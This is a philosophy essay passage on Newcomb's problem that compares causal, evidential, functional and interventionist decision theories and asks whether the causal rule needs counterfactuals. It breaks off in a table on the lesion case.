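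The standard explanation follows David Lewis's "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). Lewis thought counterfactuals are vague, but that we normally settle the vagueness by keeping the past as much like the actual past as possible. On this reading, the future depends on the present, but the past doesn't, apart from a small adjustment just before the supposed event. He allowed that some contexts call for a different reading, as when we say that if the match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it. But he didn't think Newcomb's problem was such a context. Because the act has no causal influence on the million, someone who takes both boxes should say that they would have been $1,000 poorer if they had taken only one.

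The building example shows that we shouldn't let a known fact vary when we suppose an act. Horgan's question is about a fact that the agent doesn't know, since Newcomb's agent can't see into the opaque box. The example seems to support the causal theorist, because jumping because "there would be a net" would be a fatal mistake, and so we should decide using the reading that holds the absence of a net fixed. But you also shouldn't jump according to Jeffrey's rule. You can see that there is no net, so the probability that there is one, given that you jump, is practically zero.

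### Why hold the past fixed?

A causal theorist could say that the standard reading is what English counterfactuals mean. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions this for an agent who hasn't decided yet. Such an agent can reasonably say, "If I were to one-box, I would get a million," and it would be bizarre for it to say, "If I were to one-box, I would get nothing." But the essay doesn't press the point, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how to read the counterfactuals in their formula. That stipulation defines U, but it doesn't show that a rational agent maximises U rather than the quantity defined with backtracking counterfactuals.

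Another answer is that we should hold fixed whatever the act doesn't causally influence, since an agent making a decision is interested in what it can affect. This gives the standard verdict, but it is very close to the causal rule. Someone who doubts that only causal influence matters to a choice will also doubt that causal influence should determine which counterfactuals to use.

Horgan thought he had a stronger argument for the backtracking reading. As Craig reports it, the agent is virtually certain that the predictor was right in the actual world, so worlds in which the predictor errs are irrelevant to the decision. If the agent ignores those worlds, the nearest world in which it takes one box has the million in it, and the nearest one in which it takes both does not. Horgan thought that defenders of the standard reading had no comparable argument and could only repeat the dominance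 argument.

This argument doesn't seem to be neutral either. A causal theorist can share the agent's confidence that the predictor is right about what the agent will actually do, and still think that the predictor would have been wrong if the agent had done something else. To get from this confidence to a conclusion about the unperformed act, Horgan has to assume that the agent's evidence about the actual world should determine which other worlds matter, which the causal theorist denies. The argument is also much weaker for a predictor with R = 0.6 than for a nearly perfect one, because the agent can't dismiss worlds in which the less accurate predictor errs. U with backtracking counterfactuals still favours one box at R = 0.6.

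The causal theorist can also appeal to other decisions. Many people think that someone who believes the lesion story should smoke, and this verdict requires holding the lesion fixed. If we let the lesion vary with the act, as Horgan lets the prediction vary, someone who abstained would probably have had no lesion, and abstaining would have the higher U. The smoking case therefore supports the standard reading without assuming anything about Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer who accepts the verdict about smoking has to explain why we should backtrack to a prediction but not to a lesion.

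*Two-boxing is irrational* instead asks whether the standard counterfactuals, even if true, could justify taking both boxes. Suppose a businessman wants only to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place. He believes that his rival would have made $1 million, so he now wants to make more than $1 million. This new aim can be stated without a counterfactual, and it rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. According to the essay, a counterfactual aim can justify an act only by producing an ordinary aim of this kind.

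The two-boxer wants more than they would get by taking one box. Once they decide to take both, they believe that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would bring nothing, so their ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But they can't deny that they will get more than nothing if they take one box, because all their evidence indicates that one-boxers get a million. The essay concludes that the two-boxer has no acceptable reason for preferring two boxes. This conclusion depends on the principle about aims, which the two-boxer can reject. A causal theorist will think an act is fully justified if it is certain to leave someone $1,000 better off than the alternative would.

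### Horgan's stalemate

Horgan later became less optimistic about showing that two-boxers are irrational, and in 1985 he called the dispute a stalemate. *Against Newcomb* (2025) describes his later essays, in which he replaced the argument about counterfactuals with one about *act-independent knowledge*. This is knowledge an agent has without relying on evidence about which act it will perform. An agent facing the two boxes knows from the predictor's record that it will very probably act as predicted, even if it has no idea what it will do.

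Horgan gave two arguments about what the agent has the power to do, assuming for simplicity that the agent is certain the prediction is correct.

The two-boxer reasons that the agent cannot change the contents of the opaque box and that, whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one.

One-boxers start from the knowledge that the prediction will match the agent's choice, so they argue that the agent cannot make the prediction false. On this view, the agent can take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000, but it cannot get $1,001,000 or leave with nothing. Taking one box therefore leads to the better of the two outcomes the agent can achieve.

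Each argument assumes that the agent cannot change one thing and derives the rest from that. Horgan thought it was rational to rely on act-independent knowledge and take one box, but he could not show that rationality required this. He came to see the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of being rational.

*Against Newcomb* objects that no one can know, independently of the act, that the prediction will match the act, because knowing this requires knowing both the prediction and the act. That seems too strict. I can know that two copies of today's newspaper carry the same headline without having read either, because I know how newspapers are printed. *Against Newcomb* replies that an agent who knew about such a mechanism would have nothing to deliberate about, which amounts to doubting whether anyone could face the problem.

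### Dorst's dilemma for Gibbard and Harper

Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave to the counterfactuals about the boxes when applying their formula. They concluded that if these objections are correct, Gibbard and Harper's method doesn't adequately represent rational choice.

Dorst turns a similar complaint into a dilemma. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that it is right in the vast majority of nearby possible worlds in which the agent faces the choice. If the agent thought the predictor was often wrong in those worlds, it could hardly be confident that the predictor is right this time, because for all the agent knows, any of those worlds could be the actual one.

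Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor is right in every nearby world. The agent takes one box in some of these worlds and both boxes in others. In the nearest one-boxing world, the predictor expected one-boxing and put the million in the opaque box. In the nearest two-boxing world, it expected two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. So the million would be there if the agent took one box, but not if it took both. This contradicts Gibbard and Harper's claim that the box's contents would be the same whichever choice the agent made. One-boxing therefore has a U of $1,000,000, and two-boxing has a U of $1,000.

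Gibbard and Harper would object that the money's causal independence guarantees that the two counterfactuals have the same truth value. Dorst answers with the example of a man whose only chance in his life to visit the zoo is today. If he goes, it was true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays at home, it was false. The truth of a claim about last year therefore depends on his choice, even though his choice doesn't cause anything to happen last year. So a state can depend counterfactually on an act without depending on it causally, and Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence is wrong.

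The causal theorist must therefore either keep the formula with counterfactuals and accept that it is sometimes rational to take one box, or insist on taking both and find another way to represent what an act causes. Dorst leans towards the first option but doesn't argue for it.

The zoo example shows that the definition needs repair, but it is a special case because the claim about last year is partly about today, unlike a claim about whether a box contains banknotes. The rest of the argument depends on which worlds are nearby. On Lewis's standard reading, the nearest world in which the agent chooses differently has the same past until shortly before the choice, including the same prediction, so the predictor is wrong there. A causal theorist can accept this and still trust the predictor. A good thermometer is right in nearly every situation we are likely to be in, but it would be wrong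 if someone pushed the needle by hand. Dorst assumes that the worlds the agent might be in, for all the agent knows, are largely the same as the worlds that matter for the counterfactuals. The causal theorist has to deny this, and so still needs a reason for the standard reading.

### Functional decision theory

A one-boxer who would smoke in the lesion story needs to explain how a prediction differs from a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a good predictor uses a model of the agent's reasoning to work out what the agent will decide, while a lesion contains no such model.

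Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336. Neither influences the other, but their displays depend on the same mathematical function, a relation they call *subjunctive dependence*. The colours of two calculators that happen to be pink don't depend on each other in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

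According to functional decision theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function it is computing, and choose the output with the best results. The agent asks what would happen if "this very decision process" gave a different answer. In Newcomb's problem with R = 0.99, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The agent represents the situation as a network of variables. The output of its decision procedure determines its act and also, with 99% reliability, the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the box.
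2. It supposes that the procedure's output is "take one box". In this hypothetical, it takes one box, and the predictor has a 0.99 chance of having worked this out and supplied the million. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
3. It supposes that the output is "take both". It then takes both boxes, and the million is there with a chance of only 0.01. The expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
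4. The first figure is higher, so the procedure's output is "take one box", and the agent takes one box.

A causal agent could use the same network, but it would change only the act and not the procedure's output. The prediction would then stay the same, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. They also think the dominance argument can't decide between the theories, because each way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance. If the agent holds fixed the link between its procedure and the prediction, switching to two boxes also changes the prediction and leaves the agent worse off.

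The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 are also the news values of the two acts, but functional decision theory differs from Jeffrey's rule in the lesion case. An agent following functional decision theory supposes that its procedure outputs smoking, then that it outputs abstaining. Neither output affects whether it has the lesion, so it smokes. It also refuses to pay in the blackmail case, because paying wouldn't affect whether there is a scandal.

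The theory has a more surprising consequence when both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the million still leaves the thousand behind, because it reasons that if its procedure's output on seeing a full box were "take both", the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. Its expected payoff is then $990,010 if its procedure leaves the thousand on seeing a full box, and $11,000 if it doesn't. Leaving the thousand seems perverse to causal and evidential theorists, since the agent already knows that the box is full.

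Yudkowsky and Soares defend this verdict with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver offers to rescue someone dying in the desert if they will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, both causal and evidential agents would keep the money, so the driver leaves them behind. An agent following functional decision theory would pay, so the driver rescues it. Many people think paying is rational here, even though they would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two decisions have the same structure. A causal theorist can explain why people judge them differently by saying people feel bound by a promise to someone who saved their life.

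### Supposing that a function gives a different output

The main objection to functional decision theory is that nobody has a settled account of the counterfactuals it uses. If a function's output on a given input is "take one box", then that is its output in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. It is therefore impossible for the output to be "take both", and on Lewis's account a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. So "if the output were 'take both', the box would be empty" and "if the output were 'take both', the box would be full" are both true, and an agent can't use them to compare its options.

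Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory is that it lacks an account of how changing a mathematical fact would affect everything else. Their calculation needs a network that shows these effects, and they say it isn't clear how to construct one. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though that claim may be contradictory.

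A mathematician who works out what follows if a conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is false, so this reasoning resembles an indicative conditional. The agent, however, needs to know what would follow if its procedure had an output that, by the end of its deliberation, it knows the procedure doesn't have. If it used only its uncertainty about the output, it would be conditioning on a claim about its own decision, and the theory would be much closer to Jeffrey's. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version, but say that we lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical claims.

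Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* also concedes that the work is unfinished. It replies that many discussions of causal decision theory take causal counterfactuals for granted, so functional decision theory is no worse off if we find it obvious how the world would have looked had the output been different. This is a fair reply to someone who treats causal counterfactuals as self-evident, but causal theorists can usually say which worlds they have in mind, even if they disagree about which is nearest.

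*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent first calculates what causal decision theory recommends, then looks for processes in the world that probably compute the same function as its own decision process. It considers how well it would do if its choice also determined what those processes do. But it isn't always clear whether two processes compute the same function. Suppose one calculator shows −4 and another, built to leave out minus signs, shows 4. We could say that they do the same sum and display it differently, or that they compute different functions. The same question arises about a predictor whose method only loosely resembles the agent's reasoning.

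### Placing the decision before the prediction

*The philosopher's paradox* lists Wolfgang Spohn with Horgan among the defenders of one-boxing. Spohn argued in 2012 that ordinary causal reasoning can lead an agent to take one box without backtracking or impossible suppositions. The usual description of Newcomb's problem includes the act, the prediction and the money, but leaves out what causes the act. Spohn adds the agent's decision situation, which consists of its beliefs, desires and intentions. This situation causes the agent to take one box or both. If it is already in place when the predictor examines the agent, it also causes the prediction.

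Suppose the agent can settle its intention before the predictor acts and will carry it out, and that R = 0.9. Deciding on one box then gives a 0.9 chance of the million, because the decision helps to cause the prediction. The U of deciding on one box is $900,000, compared with $101,000 for deciding on both. We calculate these figures by holding the past fixed and counting only effects that come after the decision. If we again ignore the decision, the prediction seems to depend on the later act, but only because the decision is a cause of both.

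Causal theorists can accept most of this. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would bind itself to one box if it could do so before the prediction, but wouldn't bind itself not to smoke in the lesion story. The disagreement is about what the agent should do after the prediction. An agent who had decided on one box could still reconsider. It would be 90% confident that the million was there, so by the causal rule one-boxing would be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. It would then have a reason to change its mind, and the new decision would come too late to affect the prediction.

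If the agent can't change its mind, it made its real choice earlier and only carries it out in front of the boxes. If it can change its mind, an accurate predictor will try to foresee its final decision, so an early intention that the agent is going to abandon won't bring it the million. Spohn's argument therefore works only if the agent's early decision lasts. In Neal's version of the problem, the agent doesn't hear about the boxes until they are full, so it can't make that decision in time.

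## Whether the causal rule needs counterfactuals

Horgan and Dorst could use the causal rule to argue for taking one box because Gibbard and Harper had stated it in counterfactuals, which people can read in more than one way. A causal theorist might avoid their arguments by stating the rule in terms of causes, chances or interventions instead. Several philosophers restated it around 1980, partly because the original formula gives the wrong result for a bet on a coin.

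### The bet on an untossed coin

The bet from earlier costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets. Its value should be

0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50

But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

Conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the coin would land heads or it would not, may not fix this. As Gallow notes, one can accept the principle and still deny that there is a definite outcome. Several worlds might be tied for nearest. The coin lands heads or doesn't in each, so "it would land heads or it would not" is true whichever world we pick. But "it would land heads" is true if we pick some of these worlds and false if we pick others, so there is still no fact for the agent to have a credence in.

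### Summing over what the agent can't change

Brian Skyrms, one of the philosophers who accused Jeffrey's rule of managing the news, thought counterfactuals were too ambiguous to serve as a starting point. His rule divides the facts in two. Each K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each C describes factors that the agent may influence. With u for the utility of an outcome, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula as

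U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

The inner sum is an ordinary news value, calculated as if the agent knew K. The outer sum averages these values, weighting each by the agent's credence in that K.

For the coin bet, the relevant K is that the coin is fair, which the agent is sure of, and the Cs are heads and tails. The inner sum is 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100), so the bet is worth −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem there are two Ks, that the million is there (credence p) and that it isn't (credence 1 − p). K and the act together determine the payoff, so the sums are the same as Gibbard and Harper's, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

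One-boxing is still evidence of the million, but that makes no difference here because the formula uses P(K) and not P(K|A).

David Lewis's rule of 1981 looks almost the same:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Here, each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. The other is that taking one box would bring nothing and taking both would bring $1,000. The agent has credence p in the first and 1 − p in the second, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is again $1,000 higher.

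The rule is more useful when the agent doesn't know what causes what. Stalnaker's example is a man who can't tell whether smoking causes cancer or a gene explains the correlation. Suppose he values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1000, and divides his credence among three hypotheses.

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Chance of cancer if he smokes | Chance of cancer if he abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
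| Smoking is harmful | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Smoking is harmless, and he has the gene | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smoking is harmless, and he lacks the gene | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

His overall chance of cancer is 0.25 if he smokes and 0.15 if he abstains. U is therefore 10 − 250 = −240 for smoking and −150 for abstaining, so he should abstain. The whole difference in risk comes from the top row. If he became certain that smoking was harmless, he should smoke.

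Lewis's formula contains no counterfactuals, but not just any set of states can serve as K. Lewis noticed that if each state fixed how well off the agent would end up, every act would have the same expected utility. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to know which states are dependency hypotheses, and that requires causal knowledge.

His rule also gives no answer if the agent is certain that some act and some K won't occur together. V(A and K) is an average over the cases in which both hold, so it is undefined if the agent gives those cases zero credence. For example, an agent who was certain that the predictor is perfect would have zero credence that it will take both boxes and find the million. Lewis didn't think this mattered, because he held that a rational agent is never that certain of anything. If the agent gives the predictor even a tiny chance of error, two-boxing is better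 by $1,000.

### Splitting a world's credence

Lewis assumed that there was a fact about what an untossed coin's chance of landing heads would be if it were tossed, though not about how it would land. James Joyce doubted that there were facts even about such chances. If you had one more child than you ever actually do, what would be the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist? Joyce thought that the actual facts don't make any answer reasonable.

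Joyce and Howard Sobel instead used imaging, which we met earlier as a way of moving credence from the possibilities in which an agent two-boxes to those in which it takes one box. There, all the credence in each possibility moved to a single place. Sobel and Joyce allow it to split. Let T(w, A, v) be the share of world w's credence that goes to world v when we suppose that the agent does A. Then

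P_A(v) = Σ P(w) × T(w, A, v), summing over w

U(A) = Σ P_A(v) × D(v), summing over v

where D(v) is how desirable v is. An agent who is sure that it will decline the coin bet has all its credence in worlds without a toss. When it supposes that it bets, half of that credence goes to worlds where the coin lands heads and half to worlds where it lands tails, so the bet is worth −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem, there is no need to split anything. Credence moves from each world to one with the same contents in the opaque box, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. This works even with a perfect predictor, because a world can receive credence that it didn't have before.

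In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) treats Lewis's and Sobel's formulas as two cases of this scheme. For Sobel, T(w, A, v) is the chance, in w, that v would come about if the agent did A. For Lewis, it is the agent's credence in v given A and the dependency hypothesis that holds in w. The formulas agree whenever the two values of T are equal.

| Version | What the agent's credence is spread over | Value of the coin bet | Two-boxing's lead |
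|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | Counterfactuals about outcomes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Skyrms | Factors outside its influence | −$99.50 | $1,000 |
| Lewis | Dependency hypotheses | −$99.50 | $1,000 |
| Sobel and Joyce | Worlds, shifted to worlds where it acts | −$99.50 | $1,000 |

Gallow proves that the versions agree under certain conditions. Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's if each act has a definite outcome and an outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Lewis's formula matches Sobel and Joyce's if there are facts about what the chances would be, the shares of credence follow those chances, and the agent has no information from the future that would make it distrust the chances.

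Rabinowicz shows what happens without that last condition. An agent is certain that an act has a 0.5 chance of leading to a good result, but has a hunch that the result will come about if it acts. Suppose the act is a bet that wins $100 or loses $200, and the agent's credence in winning, given that it bets, is 0.9. By Sobel's formula the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $200 = −$50, but by Lewis's it is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. Rabinowicz argues that Lewis couldn't dismiss such hunches as irrational, since Lewis held that decision theory should advise agents on the basis of the beliefs they have, rational or not.

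Reuben Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives a case in which the information seems trustworthy. Smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. You enjoy smoking and are deciding whether to smoke when an oracle shows you that a future medical test will find your lungs black. Sobel's version gives you a reason to abstain, because smoking would raise the chance of cancer, but Lewis's doesn't, because your lungs will be black anyway.

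Lewis thought foreknowledge was a much harder problem for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that it poses no new difficulty for a suitable version of the causal theory. Newcomb's problem doesn't involve foreknowledge, since neither the predictor nor the agent can see into the future.

### Is the causal rule about causes at all?

In 2023, Brian Hedden argued that "do what is most likely to cause good results" is bad advice, though one might expect a rule about causes to take this form. He concluded that "counterfactual decision theory", on which agents should choose the act that would have the best outcome, differs from causal decision theory proper and is better.

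In one of his cases, which Gallow discusses, you want a window broken, and someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you also throw a rock, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window itself. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 and the effort of throwing subtracts 1. The window will break whatever you do, so throwing is worth 9 and not throwing is worth 10. But you *cause* the window to break only if you throw, so an agent who wanted to cause good results would have a reason to throw.

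In another of Hedden's cases, you can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home. You care only about whether you walk and whether you get cake or jello, and the dessert is already made. You should obviously walk. But going for a walk doesn't cause you to go for a walk, so a theory based only on an act's effects would leave out your only reason to walk.

Gallow agrees about both choices but denies that any causal decision theorist had defended the rule that Hedden attacks. Every version of the theory advises you not to throw, as Hedden himself accepts. For the walk, Gallow does the sum using Lewis's formula. Walking with cake is worth 4, walking with jello and sitting with cake are each worth 2, and sitting with jello is worth 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, then

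U(walk) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

U(sit) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The formula counts the value of the walk because it uses V(A and K), which includes the act. Hedden worried that K, Lewis's dependency hypothesis, might settle whether you walk, since your walking doesn't causally depend on your walking. "Sit, and K" would then be a contradiction. Gallow replies that a dependency hypothesis describes how other things depend on your choice and leaves open what you choose.

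This dispute depends on a difference between two relations that people call causation. One holds between events, as when a throw breaks a window. The other holds when *whether* one thing happens affects *whether* another does, as when catching the bus or missing it affects whether we arrive on time. Gallow calls the second relation "causal influence" and thinks causal decision theory needs it. If you threw the rock, you may have to pay for the window because your throw broke it, even though you had no control over whether it broke. Hedden's cases therefore count against a rule about what an act brings about, but not against a rule about what the agent can influence.

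Gallow also argues that causal decision theory was counterfactual from the start. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used counterfactuals openly, Lewis took his dependency hypotheses to be combinations of counterfactuals about chances, and Sobel and Joyce explained imaging in terms of what would happen. Even Skyrms, who seems to be an exception, proposed that "if I did A, the chance of S would be x" is true when A, together with the factors outside the agent's influence, fixes the chance of S at x. Given that analysis, he was willing to accept both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's. On Gallow's reading, Lewis explained influence in terms of counterfactuals, while Skyrms did the reverse.

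I find Gallow's history persuasive, but it doesn't show that the rule needs counterfactuals. Lewis's main thesis was that an agent should maximise expected utility calculated with dependency hypotheses. The claim that these hypotheses are combinations of counterfactuals was a "subsidiary thesis", which he put forward much more tentatively. Gallow himself says that the founders preferred the name "causal" partly so that people with other accounts of influence could join them. Someone could reject every counterfactual analysis of causation and still use Lewis's formula to justify taking both boxes.

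### Cutting the arrow into the act

Computer scientists and statisticians represent influence with *causal graphs*, which philosophers have since brought into decision theory. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the agent's brain state at the time of the scan to both the act and the prediction, but no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act each have an arrow to the payoff.

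To assign probabilities to this graph, suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that it was in a "one-boxing" state when the predictor scanned it and 0.5 that it was in a "two-boxing" state. The predictor reads the state perfectly, and agents act in line with their state nine times in ten.

1. With the whole graph in place, the agent has credence 0.45 that it was in the one-boxing state and will take one box, and 0.05 that it was in the two-boxing state and will take one box. Given that it takes one box, the million is therefore there with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. This yields the news value of $900,000.
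2. Now suppose that something from outside sets the act to "one box". We delete the arrow from the brain state to the act, since the state no longer determines what the agent does, and leave every other arrow alone.
3. The agent's credence about its brain state stays at 0.5, so its credence in the million also stays at 0.5. Taking one box is worth $500,000.
4. Setting the act to "both boxes" in the same way gives 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

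Judea Pearl, who developed much of this method, writes "do(A)" for such an outside change, or *intervention*, and treats it as a special kind of supposition. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a different way to get the same answer. They keep the original graph and add a variable for the agent's intervention, with an arrow to the act. The agent then conditions on the intervention in the ordinary way. The intervention affects the act but has no connection to the brain state, so it isn't evidence of what the predictor saw. As Stern says, a causal theorist can then agree with Jeffrey that we should choose the option that is evidence for the best outcome, provided the option is the intervention and not the act.

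Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* revisits and extends this proposal, reaching the two-box verdict with only a graph and conditional probabilities. But the agent's choice may not be an intervention. The predictor is accurate because people's brain states affect what they choose. If the agent's choice came from outside that system, the predictor's record would be no evidence about the agent's own case, and an evidential theorist would take both boxes too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock suggested in 1996 that an agent should pretend that its act is free of causal influence. An evidential theorist will ask why the agent should pretend something it believes is false. A causal theorist can answer that the pretence excludes irrelevant evidence about the act's origin, but this assumes that the evidence is irrelevant, which the evidential theorist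 denies.

The graphs are useful even to someone undecided about this. Stern uses them to find a new kind of Newcomb problem that doesn't depend on a common cause of the act and the state. In his example, Muggsy lives on a planet where two separate genes each make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short, dislikes smoking, and dreads cancer.

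Suppose that half the population has each gene, independently of the other, and that nobody is short without at least one of them. Two thirds of short people then have the cancer gene. But every short person without the smoking gene has the cancer gene, because one of the two must have made them short. If Muggsy abstains, he gets evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, and therefore that he has the cancer gene. So under Jeffrey's rule he has a reason to smoke, even though he doesn't like smoking and it can't help him. An intervention to abstain is not evidence about either gene, so under the interventionist rule he should abstain.

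Interventionists can face a problem if the agent has evidence from the future. An intervention is independent of the act's other causes only if the agent has no evidence of how it will act. If you knew from a future blood test that you were going to smoke, learning that you had not intervened to smoke would make it more likely that a gene was responsible. Stern responds by changing how an interventionist learns from such evidence, which he thinks requires a different conception of choice.

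### Counterfactuals as deleted equations

Interventionist methods can also bring counterfactuals back in a more precise form. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, replaces the arrows with equations, each saying how one variable depends on the variables that directly affect it. To find out what would happen if the agent did A, we delete the equation for the act, put A in its place and solve the rest. For Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expected both and 0 if it expected one. The payoff equation is

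payoff = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

The equation for Y doesn't contain A, so changing A from 0 to 1 leaves Y alone and adds $1,000.

Pearl had complained that counterfactuals are hard to check for consistency unless we derive them from a model of the underlying process. Sjölander's equations provide such a model, so nobody has to judge which possible world is nearest. But we still have to choose the equations, and someone who thinks the prediction depends on the agent's decision can write different ones.

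Sjölander's own model shows how much this matters. It includes a variable for the decision theory the agent follows, and that variable may affect the prediction. Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should impose on a whole population. Suppose that evidential agents take one box and causal agents take both. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows the causal theory instead of the evidential one. Imposing the causal theory gains everyone $1,000 from the second box but costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it does better only if

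Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If people's decision theories have even a slightly larger effect than this on what the predictor expects, the evidential population ends up richer. Like Greene's comparison of decision theories, this doesn't show that an individual in front of the boxes should take only one. The same equations favour taking two boxes when we intervene on the act, but usually favour taking one when we intervene on the theory. The model doesn't determine whether an agent should regard the act or the theory as its choice.

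### Deliberating with "if I do"

Agents might also do without counterfactuals by using indicative conditionals, such as "if I take both boxes, I'll get $1,000". *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2020) notes that decision theorists tend to distrust these because they can mislead a deliberating agent, as "if I jump, there'll be a net" would mislead the person on top of Jackson's building. But the paper argues that many indicatives help us deliberate, and that we need a way to tell which ones do.

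Keith DeRose goes further, claiming in 2010 that the conditionals of deliberation are all indicatives. "If the house were not painted, it would soon look shabby" sounds like a counterfactual, but someone deciding whether to paint it could just as well say, "If the house isn't painted, it will soon look shabby." According to *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, DeRose classes the two sentences together because he thinks we may assert them in the same conditions. DeRose (2012) explained that they do differ in content in ways that matter to deliberation. On his view, the "were" indicates that the speaker isn't relying on backtracking.

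This qualification matters more for Newcomb's problem than the grammar of the conditionals does. An agent with R = 0.9 can be fairly confident that if it takes one box, the million will be there. If it deliberates using all such indicatives, it will take one box. If it excludes those that rest on what its choice reveals about the past, it must exclude this one, and it no longer has that reason to leave the thousand.

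Cantwell (2013), in *Conditionals in causal decision theory*, argues that a causal theory can be based on indicative conditionals. His account combines Stalnaker's idea of a nearest world with branching time, in which several possible futures share one past. If an agent considers only the futures that branch from the moment of choice, the opaque box has the same contents in all of them. "If I take one box, I'll find the million" is then true only if the million is already there, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. So an indicative can give the causal verdict if we hold the past fixed, just as Horgan's counterfactuals gave the evidential verdict by letting it vary.

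### What the causal versions share

Brad Armendt, who worked on the foundations of causal decision theory, thought the versions of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel were very much alike in spirit but differed in philosophically significant ways. In Newcomb's problem, they all keep the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million the same, whether it supposes taking one box or both. Jeffrey's rule lets that credence fall from 0.9 for one box to 0.1 for both. Every causal version relies on the judgement that the agent can't influence the contents.

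An agent could make that judgement without considering a counterfactual. It might know that the predictor sealed the box yesterday and that nothing it does now can change what's inside. So Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper's case for two-boxing shows at most that a correct rule of choice must distinguish what an agent can influence from what its act merely indicates, not that the rule must mention counterfactuals.

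Counterfactuals may still be needed to explain that distinction. Saying that the agent can't influence the contents seems to mean that they would be the same whatever it did. Joyce preferred this explanation, but Gallow points out that Joyce also allowed others, including accounts of causation in terms of probabilities or objective chances. If one of those is right, the causal rule needs no counterfactuals at any level.

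Probabilistic theories of causation and causal decision theory both have to separate real influence from mere correlation. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, observes that they do this in the same way, by dividing the possibilities into carefully chosen groups and looking at the probabilities within each. The name "causal decision theory" suggests that we must understand causes before we can work out how to choose. We might instead explain causes through the choices of an agent who treats its own act as uncaused. But such an agent would already have to know what a cause is to treat its act that way.

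## Whether knowing one's own motives makes counterfactuals unnecessary

Causal theorists brought causes or counterfactuals into the rule of choice because they thought Jeffrey's evidential rule gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. Some evidential theorists agree that taking both boxes is rational, but think Jeffrey's rule already recommends it to an agent who knows itself well. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells claimed that Jeffrey's rule gives the same prescriptions as causal decision theory, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. If he was right, an agent who knows itself well could use ordinary conditional probabilities to conclude that it should take both boxes, and Newcomb's problem wouldn't show that it needs counterfactuals.

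### Noticing the urge

In the lesion case, where smoking is worth 10 and cancer −1000, abstaining was better news by 470 because smoking is a sign of the lesion. But the lesion must cause smoking somehow, most obviously by making people want to smoke, and an agent can usually tell whether it wants to. Suppose there are 800 people, half of whom feel the urge.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
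|---|---|---|---|---|
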